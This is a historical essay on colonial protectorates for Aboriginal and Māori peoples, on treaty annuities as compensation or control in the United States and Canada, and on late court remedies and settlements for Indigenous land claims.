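The protectors also helped Aboriginal defendants. They could present evidence for an accused man from their district, but La Trobe would not let them act as defence lawyers. Redmond Barry, a Melbourne barrister, served as standing counsel. Some defendants went free because they could not follow the proceedings. One was Koort Kirrup, whom settlers accused of killing two men. He was discharged in 1846 after almost fifteen months under prosecution.

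Each assistant protector eventually set up a station with a school and a store of food. In his eMelbourne entry, Michael Christie finds it hard to say how far the protectorate softened the effects of settlement, but thinks the stations at least gave survivors a refuge and some medicine. But the government would issue rations only in return for work, and Thomas blamed that policy for the small number of people living at his station. Gipps made him abandon the station in 1843.

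Thomas stayed on after 1849 as Guardian of Aborigines. In 1859 he accompanied a group of Aboriginal men who asked the Victorian government for land of their own, and some of their people settled at Coranderrk, near Melbourne, in 1863. The Crown still owned the reserve, which covered a few thousand acres, and settlers had taken nearly all the other land in the area.

### South Australia

South Australia had a protector from its foundation in 1836 and, from 1844, a law that let its courts hear unsworn Aboriginal witnesses. If the bar on such testimony was the main obstacle to prosecutions at Port Phillip, prosecutions should have gone better in South Australia.

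The Protectors gave Aboriginal people only slight protection. In 1847 South Australia hanged a white man, Thomas Donelly, for murdering an Aboriginal man, the only such execution in the colony's history. Two years later the protector, Matthew Moorhouse, investigated the killing of at least nine people, including children, at a station in the south-east. A local magistrate had no doubt that the squatter James Brown was guilty. But Aboriginal evidence could not by itself convict a man of a capital crime, an important witness vanished, and the Crown dropped the case. Changing the rule on Aboriginal evidence mattered, but settlers could still protect each other by keeping quiet.

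Moorhouse's career shows how easily a protector could become part of the violence. In 1841 the governor put him in command of a police party escorting settlers bringing sheep along the Murray River. Nettelbeck (2017), in *Colonial protection and the intimacies of Indigenous governance*, recounts how the settlers and then the police opened fire on a large group of Maraura people at the Rufus River and killed at least 30, in what she calls the colony's worst single massacre on official record. The next day Moorhouse told the prisoners to learn from the battle that white men were immensely superior and would punish any attack on them.

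The government then sent Edward John Eyre, an explorer, to live at Moorundie on the Murray as sub-protector and magistrate. His station combined a ration depot, a court and a police post. Eyre later wrote that Aboriginal people made no serious attack on Europeans in his three years there. His rations and diplomacy may have prevented attacks, but so may the memory of the killings at the Rufus River.

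Moorhouse did secure one small piece of land. In 1848 Kudnarto became the first Aboriginal woman in the colony to legally marry a European, and the government gave her a section to farm. The protector held it in trust, at Moorhouse's suggestion, so that her husband could not sell it. When she died in 1855, the government took the land back and gave her sons nothing.

### Western Australia

Western Australia's protectors caused the settlers little trouble. Normanby filled the posts in 1839 after Glenelg resigned, and Furphy finds no sign that Normanby considered whether the first man he chose was suited to the work. Charles Symmons got the job because an earl asked Normanby to find him a "small place in the Colonies, such as a gentleman may fill." The other protector, Peter Barrow, was the son of a senior Admiralty official.

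The governor, John Hutt, believed that settlers would stop taking revenge if the government reliably punished Aboriginal people for attacking them or stealing their stock. Nettelbeck describes this approach as protection through punishment. Symmons chased suspects, asked for more police and praised the prison on Rottnest Island for the terror it inspired. In 1842 he wrote that "a halo of protection now encircles the life of the white man". A later governor changed Symmons's title to Guardian of Aborigines and Protector of Settlers.

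Hutt's reasoning was plausible. A trial and a prison term may be better than a raid by armed settlers, and if arrests really replaced raids, they saved some lives. But Symmons measured success mainly by the safety of settlers and their property. The policy also made Aboriginal land easier to occupy, because people who kept resisting were imprisoned.

### New Zealand

In New Zealand, the Chief Protector had a conflict of interest built into his job. Governor Hobson appointed George Clarke, a former missionary, to the post in 1840 and also had him buy land for the Crown. Clarke was supposed to make sure that Māori kept enough land and got a fair price, but the Crown needed him to buy cheaply. He found the two duties hard to combine, and the government later relieved him of the buying.

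Clarke's department still had more influence than its Australian counterparts. In 1844, the year New South Wales rejected its evidence bill, New Zealand passed a law admitting unsworn testimony. Another law that year required officials to serve warrants on Māori outside the towns through their chiefs, and let a Māori thief pay four times the value of the stolen goods instead of going to prison.

Māori strength is the obvious explanation, since Māori still greatly outnumbered the settlers and a clumsy arrest could start a war. New Zealand's settlers also had no elected members in the legislature yet, so they could not vote such laws down as the squatters did in Sydney. Governor George Grey abolished the protectorate in 1846, the year he restored the Crown's monopoly on buying land. Donald McLean, a former protector, became the government's chief land buyer and used the language and contacts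 he had acquired in his old job.

### Humane colonization

McLean's career fits the argument of Alan Lester and Fae Dussart in *Colonization and the Origins of Humanitarian Governance* (2014). They take the protectors' good intentions seriously but argue that humane government developed together with settler colonization and helped to organize it. An official who persuaded people to live at a station, farm a small plot and obey British law might sincerely believe he was saving their lives, but he was also making it easier for squatters to use the rest of their country.

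This interpretation explains the wording of Gipps's instructions and the work of Eyre and Symmons better than a simple charge of hypocrisy. It is less convincing on Thomas's refusal to supply hostages or Sievwright's failed prosecutions, which obstructed the government and infuriated settlers. One squatter called Sievwright "the most unpopular man that ever breathed", and Gipps's government dismissed him in 1842 amid accusations about his private life.

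The protectors' defenders can also cite the records the protectors kept. Robinson travelled through the district for years, writing down what survivors and settlers told him about killings, often with names and places. No court used most of his notes, but they are one of the main sources for later registers of massacres in western Victoria, and they have made the killings harder to deny.

### Counting the dead

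The historian Lyndall Ryan, of the University of Newcastle in New South Wales, led the fullest national count of frontier massacres. Her team defined a massacre as the killing of six or more people who could not defend themselves. They identified more than 400 massacres of Aboriginal people between 1788 and 1930, which killed over 10,000 people, and found that police or other government agents took part in about half of the massacres.

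In an earlier study of Port Phillip between 1836 and 1851, Ryan concluded that settler massacres killed more than 11% of the Aboriginal population known in 1836. The protectorate existed for most of those years, so it did not stop mass killing. Her figures can't show whether it reduced the number of deaths. In the rest of New South Wales, Gipps gave the job of protection to his commissioners of Crown lands. Comparing the two regions' death tolls would not isolate the effect of the protectors, because settlers occupied the regions at different speeds.

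The count also excludes killings of fewer than six people, such as the four deaths that led to the Muston's Creek trial and the shooting of Jim Crow. It may miss massacres after Myall Creek because the killers hid them, which would make the law look more effective than it was.

Victoria's Yoorrook Justice Commission, an Aboriginal-led inquiry with the powers of a royal commission, published its final reports in July 2025. It counted about 50 massacres in Victoria by the end of the 1860s, which killed nearly 1,000 Aboriginal people. It also found that the Aboriginal population had fallen from 60,000 to 15,000 by 1851, and that killing, disease, child removal and the destruction of culture together amounted to genocide. Three of the five commissioners did not approve including the key findings, and the report gives no reason.

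Many historians estimate that the population in the 1830s was about 10,000 to 15,000, much lower than the figure of 60,000, so it is uncertain how far the population fell. By either estimate, massacres killed far fewer people than disease, hunger and smaller attacks combined. The protectors' flour and medicine may therefore have saved more lives than their prosecutions could have, although gathering sick people at a station could also spread disease.

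## Were treaty annuities compensation or a means of control?

Treaty annuities were debts owed to Indigenous nations in the United States and Canada for land they had given up. Yet officials attached conditions to these payments and sometimes held them back, as the government in Victoria could do with the flour that protectors handed out as a gift. Historians therefore ask whether annuities were a price for land or a way to manage the people who had sold it.

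### From the treaty to the pay table

The Treaty of Greenville, signed in 1795 after the Battle of Fallen Timbers, shows the basic form of an annuity. The United States gave the nations of the Ohio country goods worth $20,000 and promised them $9,500 worth every year from then on. Larger nations, such as the Delawares and Shawnees, would each get $1,000 worth, and smaller ones $500.

Congress had to vote each year to release the money a treaty promised. Officials then bought the goods and sent them west to the government agent responsible for each nation, who set a day for people to collect their share.

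After the War of 1812 the payments grew, and the government increasingly made them in cash. The legal scholar Bethany Berger, in a review for Jotwell, explains that this was largely because Native recipients insisted on metal coin, which was worth more than the paper notes of regional banks. Coin was so scarce on the frontier that some agents lent it out and kept the interest. Traders came on payment day to sell goods and to collect debts they said people owed them. Hall (2023), in *Patterns of Plunder*, concludes that agents systematically cheated Native people of their annuities between 1851 and 1887, which worsened severe poverty on the reservations.

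Some treaties replaced Congress's yearly vote with a trust fund. The government kept the purchase price, invested it and paid the nation only the interest, so a price of $100,000 invested at 5% would yield $5,000 a year. The Senecas of western New York had an early fund. When they sold most of their land in 1797, the buyer put $100,000 into shares of the Bank of the United States, which the president held for them. A trust fund made a nation less dependent on Congress's yearly vote but exposed it to losses if officials invested badly.

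### Debt as a route to cession

In a February 1803 letter to the governor of Indiana Territory (*Extract from Thomas Jefferson to William Henry Harrison*), President Jefferson explained how debt could lead Indians to give up land. The government ran trading houses that sold goods to Indians. Jefferson planned to expand them and would "be glad to see the good & influential individuals among them run in debt". When debts grow beyond what these individuals can pay, he wrote, "they become willing to lop them off by a cession of lands."

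The method turned private debts into a reason to sell common land. A chief who had bought cloth and gunpowder on credit owed the debt personally, but the land he could help sign away belonged to his nation.

Jefferson presented the exchange as good for both sides. He expected Indians who took up farming to find their forests useless and to trade them for tools and household goods. He also wanted the trading houses to charge only enough to cover their costs. But in the same letter he wrote of shutting a hand to crush the Indians, so he did not see the two sides as equals bargaining freely.

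The Choctaw sale of 1805 followed Jefferson's plan closely. The government paid roughly $50,000 at signing, of which $48,000 went to settle the Choctaws' debts to merchants and claims against them for damage. Jefferson's government took advantage of the debt, but its shops had not created most of it, since the main creditor was a British trading firm in Spanish Florida.

An annuity could make this problem worse, because a nation with a guaranteed income was a good credit risk. Traders could lend against next year's payment and then press for a new treaty to clear the debt. New Zealand's government used credit in a similar way in the 1870s, but it could also bar private buyers from particular blocks of land.

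### Connolly's account

The historian Emilie Connolly has done the most to make treaty annuities a central subject in American history, where they had been marginal. She set out her argument in an article, *Fiduciary Colonialism* (2022), and extended it in a book, *Vested Interests* (2025). A fiduciary manages property for another person's benefit. *Vested Interests* describes a federal government that took Native land and then acted as trustee of the money it owed for it.

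She first argues that paying in instalments let the government take possession of land, sell it to settlers, and use the proceeds to pay the people who had given it up. The government needed little cash of its own and avoided the cost of a war.

The unpaid balance also gave officials leverage over the sellers. Legal History Blog's *Cromwell Article Prize to Connolly* (2023) summarizes Connolly's finding that the government withheld payments to obtain more land and to force people to move. In 1830, for example, while Georgia was trying to break up the Cherokee Nation, the War Department stopped paying the annuity into the nation's treasury and instead offered it to individual Cherokees, at less than 50 cents each. Later in the century, agents withheld money from people who would not send their children to boarding school.

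Investment is the third part of her argument. Officials put most of the trust money into state bonds, and the states spent what they borrowed on canals, railways, roads and banks, which brought in more settlers. Connolly's *Indian Trust Funds and the Routes of American Capitalism, 1795-1865* (2018) follows the funds of the Senecas, the Chickasaws, and an alliance of Odawas, Ojibwes and Potawatomis from around Lake Michigan. She found that state and federal officials and bond brokers compelled the Chickasaws and Choctaws to invest in Alabama after their expulsion. Alabama's state bank also backed private firms that transported and fed Native people during their removal.

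The evidence that annuities gave the government a hold over sellers is stronger than the evidence that Native money made much difference to expansion. The federal trust fund held about $3 million in 1860, whereas American states already owed close to $200 million in the early 1840s. The canals would mostly have gone ahead without this money. It could still have mattered to a state struggling to sell its bonds, and the injustice to the Chickasaws did not depend on the size of their share.

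The investments were also risky. The market for state bonds collapsed in 1839, and several states stopped paying interest to the tribes' funds. The federal government made up the shortfall. Berger takes this as a sign of how much the government valued getting land with money instead of war, but an honest trustee would also have covered the loss.

### The Delawares' bonds

The handling of the Delawares' money shows both how careless the government could be as trustee and how far it would go to repair the damage. By the 1820s the Delawares had moved west several times under pressure from settlers. An 1829 treaty, under which they left Missouri, created a school fund. In 1854 they gave up most of their reservation in Kansas, which the government agreed to sell for their benefit. Under that treaty, the president was to invest the money in "safe and profitable stocks", and by 1860 the Delawares'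 general fund held nearly $1 million.

*The Case of the Abstracted Indian Bonds* (2022), by the historian Khal Schneider in the *Journal of the Civil War Era*, reports that the Delawares' account was the largest of 24 that the Interior Department held for 17 tribes. An 1841 law had required the department to put the proceeds of Indian land sales into federal bonds, but successive secretaries kept buying southern ones. Bonds from eight slave states made up 82% of the fund's value.

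A clerk named Godard Bailey kept the bonds in his office safe. In July 1860 an army contractor who was short of money persuaded him to "lend" some as security for bank loans. Bailey took more in September and December, bringing the total to about $870,000. The contractor could not repay the banks, which kept the bonds. Southern states then seceded and stopped paying interest on the rest.

The Delawares petitioned Congress in June 1862, asking for United States bonds in place of the ones they had lost. Congress acted within about six weeks. It covered the unpaid interest, restored the accounts to their original value and promised 5% a year from the Treasury. Many of the southern bonds had promised 6 or 7%, so the owners gave up some promised interest in return for a much safer debtor.

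The Delawares numbered only about a thousand and could not have threatened the United States. A government that needed only to appear fair could have blamed Bailey and the South instead of repaying the Delawares, so the repayment is good evidence against the claim that law only legitimized the taking of land. But the Delawares were also useful allies, with many of their men serving in the Union army. Congress left the Cherokees and Choctaws out of the 1862 law because their governments had sided with the Confederacy, and did not restore their money until 1871.

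The Dakota of Minnesota fared very differently that same summer. Their annuity was due in June, but Congress approved the money late and the Treasury then considered paying in paper money instead of gold. Traders refused them credit, and people went hungry. The gold reached Fort Ridgely on 18 August, the day full-scale fighting broke out. In February 1863 Congress cancelled the Dakota treaties and used annuity money to compensate settlers, although many Dakota had taken no part in the war.

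In 1862 and 1863, a whole nation could lose its annuity when some of its members fought, while a people who stayed loyal kept theirs. This made annuities a powerful means of control even when the government paid in full. They also did little to help the Delawares keep their land. Under treaties of 1860 and 1866, the Delawares sold the rest of their Kansas reservation, largely for the benefit of railway companies, and most of them moved to what is now Oklahoma.

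### What Native nations did with the money

Connolly's other main finding is that annuities helped Native nations survive. The payments were too small and came with too many conditions, but they were often the only large sum a nation had after losing its land, and many nations spent the money well.

Berger explains that early annuities resembled the yearly gifts by which Algonquian and Iroquoian peoples had long maintained alliances. Many recipients thought the goods were gifts that an ally owed them for as long as the alliance lasted, and did not accept that they were payment for land. On that understanding, no final payment could end the Americans' obligation.

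Once payments came in coin, nations used them to buy livestock and build their own infrastructure. After removal, nations used the money for farms, schools, medical care and orphanages in the west. The Cherokees, for example, supported a public school system with income from their invested funds. A nation that could pay its own teachers depended less on missionaries and federal agents.

Native governments also learned to manage the trustee. Connolly describes how councils set up business committees and legislatures took charge of national treasuries, and she finds that these bodies won back some control over their economies. Other Native governments sued their trustees. The Delawares' petition of 1862 is another example, since they knew what their treaty required and proposed the remedy themselves.

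This doesn't refute her argument about control, because the Cherokees' schools depended on money that Washington could delay. But it does count against many officials' claim that annuities simply made people dependent. These officials often cited the payments as proof that Indians lived on public charity, although the money was part of the price of the land.

A nation could do much more with an annuity paid into its treasury than with one divided among its members. The treasury could run a school with money that, split into a few dollars each, might go straight to traders. When the War Department offered the Cherokees' annuity to individuals, it was attacking the form of payment that had been most useful to them.

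### What the land was worth

Converting an annuity to a lump sum makes it easier to judge whether it was fair compensation. In 1805 the Choctaws gave up about 4.1 million acres in return for about $50,000 at signing and $3,000 worth of goods a year. At 6% interest, a fund of $50,000 would pay for those goods forever, so the total price was about $100,000, or 2.4 cents an acre.

The government's minimum price for public land was then $2 an acre, which overstates what the Choctaws' land was worth in 1805 because settlers would take decades to buy it. Suppose every acre sold 30 years later at $1.25, the minimum price from 1820. At 6% interest, that $1.25 would have been worth 1.25 ÷ 1.06³⁰, or about 22 cents, in 1805. This is still nine times what the Choctaws got. The cost of surveying and selling the land would reduce the difference, and the poorest land took even longer to sell, but neither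 is likely to account for most of it.

In 1859 the Senate decided that the Choctaws should receive what the government had made from the land they gave up in 1830, minus its costs and the payments it had already made to them. Officials calculated the balance at almost $3 million, including a small allowance for land still unsold. The Supreme Court upheld most of the award in 1886, more than half a century after the Choctaws had left Mississippi.

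Some treaties tied the payment to the price the government got when it resold the land. In 1832 the Chickasaws agreed that the government would sell their land and hold the proceeds for them, less expenses, and the Delaware treaty of 1854 was similar. Both nations received far more per acre than the Choctaws had in 1805. The Chickasaws' fund came to over $3 million, though they had to pay for their own removal out of it. They also lost their homeland, and officials decided how to invest the money. The two treaties came much closer to paying market value but gave the government as much control as before.

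### The Robinson treaties

The Supreme Court of Canada's *Ontario (Attorney General) v. Restoule* (2024) describes how British officials replaced one-off payments for land with annuities in 1818, usually about $10 a person, whatever the size or value of the territory. This let the government spread its spending while it opened more land to settlers. In 1850 the Anishinaabe of the upper Great Lakes got a different promise, an annuity that would grow if their land proved valuable.

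From 1845 the colonial government licensed mines north of Lake Huron and Lake Superior, although it had no treaty there. The Anishinaabe objected. In November 1849 Chiefs Shingwaukonse and Nebenaigoching led about 100 people to protest at a Mica Bay mine. The governor general had the protesters arrested but also ordered the government to negotiate.

The government's instructions to its negotiator, William Benjamin Robinson, limited the whole cost to what a notional fund of £25,000, or $100,000, could support. The treaties covered more than 100,000 square kilometres, about 25 million acres, so the price was at most 0.4 cents an acre. Officials thought the land poor, and the province was in financial trouble.

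Robinson offered each group £2,000 at once, plus £600 a year for the Huron nations (about $1.70 a person) and £500 a year for the Superior nations (about $1.60 a person). Shingwaukonse asked for the usual $10 a person and repeated his request twice. Robinson replied that those who signed would be paid and those who refused would get nothing. Shingwaukonse signed after the other Huron chiefs had accepted.

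To make up for the low starting figure, each treaty contained what lawyers now call the Augmentation Clause. It had four parts:

1. If the territory ever produced enough for the government to raise the annuity "without incurring loss", the annuity would rise "from time to time".
2. The amount for each person would not exceed £1, then worth $4, in any year.
3. The Queen could order a "further sum" beyond that limit.
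4. If the population fell below two-thirds of its 1850 level, the annuity would fall in proportion.

The first part gave the Anishinaabe a share in the land's future value, which no earlier treaty in the region had done. The third let those who would pay that share decide its size. Under the fourth, the government would pay less if disease killed enough Anishinaabe people.

### Four dollars a head

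The government raised the annuity to $4 in 1875, after years of demands from the chiefs, and has never raised it again. The chiefs also asked for arrears, because the land had been profitable enough for an increase before 1875. Canada, Ontario and Quebec argued in court over which of them owed the arrears, and payments began only in 1903.

Inflation has since destroyed most of its value. The Prince Albert Daily Herald's *LLRIB says it will pursue ‘all legal action and political avenues necessary’* (2026) reports that $5 in 1914 had the buying power of $139.50 in 2026. The calculation for a $4 annuity is:

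- **Rise in prices:** 139.50 ÷ 5 = 27.9 times
- **What would match $4 in 1914:** 4 × 27.9 = $111.60
- **What $4 is worth now, in 1914 money:** 4 ÷ 27.9 = about 14 cents

These figures don't include price changes between 1875 and 1914, but they show that the annuity has lost about 96% of its 1914 value.

The Anishinaabe would have received little even if the annuities had kept pace with inflation. According to the trial record, the Huron treaty had 29,926 beneficiaries in 2017 and the Superior treaty had 13,546. At $4 each, the two annuities together cost less than $174,000 a year. Full adjustment for inflation would have brought that to less than $5 million, hardly a share in the wealth of a territory that includes Sudbury, one of the world's great nickel-mining districts.

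The Augmentation Clause made the Robinson treaties unusual. In March 2026, the federal government refused another First Nation's request to increase its $5 annuity, on the ground that the nation's treaty included no promise of an increase.

### *Restoule* and the price of a broken promise

The Superior nations sued in 2001 and the Huron nations in 2014. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, neither Canada nor Ontario denied that it had broken the treaties. The dispute was over what the Augmentation Clause required.

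The trial judge had read the $4 limit as applying only to the money handed to each individual. On that reading, the rest of the annuity belonged to the nations collectively and had no limit, so the Crown had to pay them a "fair share" of its net revenue from the land. The Supreme Court found instead that the treaties created a single annuity, which the Crown had to raise to $4 when it could afford to. Any increase beyond $4 was at the Crown's discretion.

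The Court gave several reasons for this narrower reading: no earlier treaty had provided for a separate, unlimited collective payment, a colony in financial trouble was unlikely to have promised one, and nobody had paid the annuity in two parts in more than 170 years. These are sensible arguments about what Robinson meant, but they are weaker evidence of what Shingwaukonse thought he was signing, because the record of the chiefs' speeches at the council has been lost.

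But the Court also held that the Crown's discretion did not allow it to do nothing. The Crown must consider from time to time whether it can afford an increase and, if it can, decide whether to grant one and how large it should be (Supreme Court of Canada, 2024). Judges can review whether it has done so honourably. Since the Crown had ignored the question after 1875, it also had to pay for the past. Nigel Bankes's commentary quotes the Court calling the Crown a "patently unreliable and untrustworthy treaty partner" on this promise.

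The Court did not treat the Crown as a trustee. A trustee must put the beneficiaries first, and the judges found no sign that the Crown had ever undertaken to do that with the ceded land or its revenue. The Crown may weigh the Anishinaabe's claim against the needs of other Canadians. The ruling therefore leaves the amount of the annuity largely to the government, subject to review by the courts.

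The Huron nations had already settled. Canada and Ontario each agreed in 2023 to pay $5 billion for past breaches, and a court approved the settlement in February 2024. Divided equally, $10 billion would be about $334,000 for each of the beneficiaries in the trial record. But the money went to a trust that the First Nations set up. *Robinson Huron Treaty fund set for one percent* (St.Pierre, 2026) describes a separate fund for certain living beneficiaries who are not on the 21 First Nations' current membership lists.

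The nations' lawyers were to receive $510 million. Castanet's *Judge says $510M in fees for lawyers in treaty case was unreasonable* reports that two of the First Nations challenged the fee, and an Ontario judge cut it to $23 million. Fifteen of the 21 nations had received less from the settlement than the lawyers had.

The Superior nations claimed much more, $126.285 billion as of 2020, or about $9.3 million for each beneficiary. In July 2024, the Supreme Court gave the Crown six months to negotiate a settlement with them or, if that failed, set an amount itself. Canada and Ontario reportedly set it at $3.6 billion in January 2025, less than 3% of the claim, and the First Nations returned to court to challenge it. The claim was probably still unresolved in the summer of 2026. *Alberta First Nation sues Ottawa over $5 treaty annuity* (Farrell, 2026), a Canadian Press report from that July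 on annuity lawsuits, mentions the Huron settlement but no Superior one.

### Did annuities slow the taking of land?

Annuities probably made it easier for governments to take land quickly. In the early 1840s, the New Zealand government bought little land because it had little cash. With annuities, Robinson could buy an area larger than Ireland with £4,000 in hand, and the United States could pay for one cession by selling the land it had just acquired. If Robinson and the United States had needed to pay a fair price in full at signing, they would have bought much less land, at least for a while.

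Colonial governments might also have seized the land without paying for it, as happened in Australia and British Columbia. An annuity was cheap enough to make a treaty more attractive than a war, so annuities may have saved lives on both sides, though they did not leave Indigenous people with more land.

Governments kept promises of fixed sums more reliably than promises that left them to decide whether to pay more. The United States replaced the Delawares' stolen bonds, and Canada never stopped paying the $4 annuity. Even people too weak to enforce a treaty could count on these payments, which is more than we would expect if law simply followed power. But Canada ignored its duty to consider further increases for almost 150 years, so the Anishinaabe had a claim under the treaty but received very little money until they found a court that would enforce that duty.

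## Do remedies that come a century later count as restraint?

In 2024 the Anishinaabe could still hold the Crown to a promise it made in the Robinson treaties of 1850. Supporters of the restraint view can argue that in such cases the law did restrain the government, but very late.

This argument depends on the difference between breaking a rule and having none. People who lose land by conquest have nothing to sue over because, as Marshall admitted in 1823, the conqueror's courts will not question such a title. But a government that promises to buy land only by a certain procedure, or to reserve part of it, has made a rule it can break. If it breaks the rule, the new owner's title is flawed until a legislature cures the flaw or a court decides that too much time has passed. Before then, descendants who find a willing court may recover something they could not have claimed without the rule.

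The obvious objection is that a remedy a century later comes too late to restrain anyone. People who lost a valley in 1795 got nothing from a judgment in 1985, and the prospect of such a distant lawsuit would hardly have deterred the officials who took it. At 6% interest, a government that knew it would owe $1 million in 100 years could have covered the debt by setting aside less than $3,000 on the day of the taking. Only a remedy with compound interest would cancel that advantage. A late payment may even complete the taking, because claimants usually have to give up their claim in return, which gives the government the secure title its predecessors failed to get.

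### The Oneidas and the Intercourse Acts

The Trade and Intercourse Acts voided any purchase of Indian land made without federal authority, but New York went on buying. The Oneidas, many of whom had fought beside the Americans in the Revolution, kept a reservation of about 300,000 acres in 1788. In 1795 they sold 100,000 acres of it to the state without a federal treaty. More sales followed, and by 1920 they held 32 acres in New York.

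Three Oneida communities, in New York, Wisconsin and Ontario, sued two counties in 1970 over the sale of 1795. They kept the test case deliberately small, asking for two years' rent on the 872 acres that the counties themselves owned. In *County of Oneida v. Oneida Indian Nation* (1985), Justice Powell held for a majority of five that the tribes could still recover damages for the sale. The eventual award was just under $35,000 before interest.

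In Maine, tribes argued that state governments had bought about two-thirds of the state without the federal approval that an old statute required. No court had ordered anyone to give land back, but the statute put enough titles in doubt to make the state negotiate. Congress settled the claims in 1980 for $81.5 million, of which $54.5 million was for buying land.

In the late 1990s the Oneidas bought several parcels in the small city of Sherrill and refused to pay property tax, arguing that the land had never legally left their reservation. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 2005. In a passage reprinted in JURIST's *Oneida Indian tribe sovereignty ruling* (2005), the Court left the 1985 ruling on damages undisturbed, but it also cited the two centuries since 1805, the Oneidas' "long delay" in seeking this kind of relief, and generations of development in the city. The Court relied partly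 on laches, a doctrine that lets judges turn away claimants who have waited too long. The Congressional Research Service's *State Regulation of Tribal Lands in New York* explains that the passage of time barred the Oneidas from reasserting sovereignty over the land.

The distinction between sovereignty and damages lasted three months. That June the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, applied laches to a land claim by the Cayugas and reversed a judgment of about $248 million, most of it interest. It later dismissed Oneida claims that, according to a brief by the State of New York, covered more than 250,000 acres. The Supreme Court declined to review that decision.

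The 1793 rule thus gave tribes leverage for about thirty years, until judges took most of it away without any change in the statute. The judges blamed the Oneidas for waiting, although the Supreme Court had not opened the federal courts to such suits until 1974. The claims that failed were also the ones that threatened the most land and money, as we would expect if law followed the balance of power.

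### Money without land

Tribes with treaties had faced a different obstacle. In 1863 Congress barred the Court of Claims, which heard money claims against the government, from hearing claims based on Indian treaties, so a tribe needed a special act of Congress to sue. According to a library note on the Indian Claims Commission's final report (1978), suits over treaties increased after Indians gained citizenship in 1924, and Congress created the Commission in 1946 to process them in a more organized way.

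The Commission had completed 546 cases and awarded about $818 million by the time it closed in 1978, according to Wikipedia's *Indian Claims Commission*. ICT, a Native American news outlet, reports that 342 cases ended in awards, which makes the average award about $2.4 million. The total was roughly $1,000 for each of the approximately 800,000 American Indians counted in the 1970 census. The Commission could award only money. It valued land at the date of the taking, usually added no interest, and could deduct some of what the government had spent on the tribe since.

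A tribe that accepted an award gave up the right to raise the claim again, but the Western Shoshone of Nevada lost that right without accepting one. Their 1863 treaty let Americans build roads and mines but ceded no land. The Commission nevertheless treated about 24 million acres as lost through gradual settlement and awarded about $26 million, which the Shoshone refused to collect. In *United States v. Dann* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the government had paid them anyway when it moved the money into a Treasury account it held as their trustee. According to a column in ICT, the Commission never sent Congress the report that was supposed to close the case. Even if that is right, the payment has ended a title that no treaty had ended, which is the effect critics of late settlements fear.

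The Sioux refused payment for the Black Hills of South Dakota. An 1868 treaty had promised them "absolute and undisturbed use" of a reservation that included the hills, and required three-quarters of the adult men to sign any cession. After prospectors found gold, Congress cut off the Sioux's rations in 1876 until they gave up the hills. About 10% of the men signed, and Congress took the land in 1877.

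In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award to the Sioux of $17.1 million, the value of their land in 1877, plus 5% simple interest, for a total of about $105 million. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land, much of which the federal government still owns. The unclaimed award has since grown to well over $1 billion. Refusing it did not restore their title, and a later suit for the land failed.

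The broken treaty still made a large difference to the award. In *Tee-Hit-Ton Indians v. United States* (1955), the Court had held that the Constitution did not require compensation for land that Indians held only by long occupancy, without formal recognition from Congress. The Sioux treaty provided that recognition, so the Sioux were entitled to interest, which made up about $88 million of the $105 million. But this was simple interest. Compounded at the same 5%, the original $17.1 million would have reached about $2.6 billion by 1980.

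### Settlements in New Zealand

New Zealand's courts long refused to enforce the Treaty of Waitangi, which a chief justice called "a simple nullity" in 1877. Parliament created the Waitangi Tribunal in 1975 and in 1985 let it investigate Crown actions as far back as 1840. The Tribunal can make the history public, but most of its recommendations do not bind the government, which negotiates settlements.

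In 1998 Ngāi Tahu, who had sold most of the South Island for very little, received an apology and NZ$170 million. Estimates of the tribe's losses range from about NZ$12 billion to NZ$20 billion. The tribe has since built assets of roughly NZ$2 billion, so even a small settlement can be worth a great deal to its recipients. But the settlement ended Ngāi Tahu's historical claims and barred the courts from reopening them.

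Such finality may not last. A 1944 statute was already supposed to settle Ngāi Tahu's grievance over Kemp's purchase, for £10,000 a year over thirty years, but the tribe kept pressing it and a later government reopened it. A settlement declared final in law still depends on later parliaments leaving it alone, as the original promises did.

The dispute over the Nelson tenths shows what a claim based on ordinary property law can achieve. The New Zealand Company had promised to reserve a tenth of its Nelson settlement for the Māori owners, and the Crown took over the arrangement in an 1845 grant. The grant covered 151,000 acres, so the owners should have kept 15,100 acres, as well as their villages, burial grounds and cultivated land. The government reserved only about 5,100 acres.

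Rore Stafford, a Māori elder, took the Crown to court on behalf of the owners' descendants. A 2014 statute settled other historical claims in the district but made an exception for his case. In 2017 the Supreme Court ruled that the Crown had owed the owners fiduciary duties. In late 2025 the Crown reportedly agreed to return about 3,000 hectares and pay NZ$420 million. Even after adjusting for inflation, that is more cash than Ngāi Tahu received in 1998 for the loss of most of the South Island.

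Stafford could identify a specific area of land and a specific group of owners, and courts know how to enforce a duty of that kind. But his suit depended on the same purchase through which the owners had lost the rest of their land. It enforced the promise of a tenth and left the other nine-tenths with the buyers.

### *Cowichan Tribes v. Canada*

Long before Europeans came, the Cowichan of Vancouver Island had a settlement of 108 longhouses on the Fraser River, in what is now Richmond, British Columbia. Law360 Canada's *Cowichan Nation descendants successful in land claims in ‘longest trial’ in Canada* reports that Governor James Douglas told the Cowichan in 1853 that Queen Victoria had instructed him to treat them "with justice and humanity" while they kept the peace. In 1859 and 1860 he withheld Indian settlements from sale so that they could become reserves.

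The Cowichan never got their reserve on the Fraser, because the official responsible for it bought part of the site. According to Hickling's *The Cowichan Decision Explained*, Richard Moody, the chief commissioner of lands, oversaw a survey that marked the village on its maps in 1859. He then used an agent and a subordinate to hide his purchase. Other officials and well-connected men bought land nearby.

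The Cowichan sued in 2014, and the trial took 513 days. Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025) records that they claimed 1,846 acres and won title to about 40% of it in August 2025. Justice Barbara Young declared most of the federal and city titles in that area invalid. She left private titles in place because the Cowichan had not asked her to cancel them, but she held that the Crown had unjustifiably infringed Cowichan title by granting the land. She ordered the governments to negotiate.

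Young also rejected the kind of argument that had defeated the Oneidas. In Hickling's summary, the Crown cannot break its duties and then rely on the passage of time to escape them. Hickling firmly defends the ruling and thinks its unusual facts make it narrow. Other courts may disagree with the ruling. In December 2025, New Brunswick's Court of Appeal held that judges cannot declare Aboriginal title (the Canadian name for customary title) over private land.

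In May 2026, the Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear an appeal from that decision. The refusal was not a ruling on whether Aboriginal title can apply to private land, although the headline of CityNews' *Aboriginal title can't apply to private land, Supreme Court of Canada decides* (2026) presents it as one. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Aboriginal Title Litigation* notes that the Court gave no reasons, as is usual when it declines a case.

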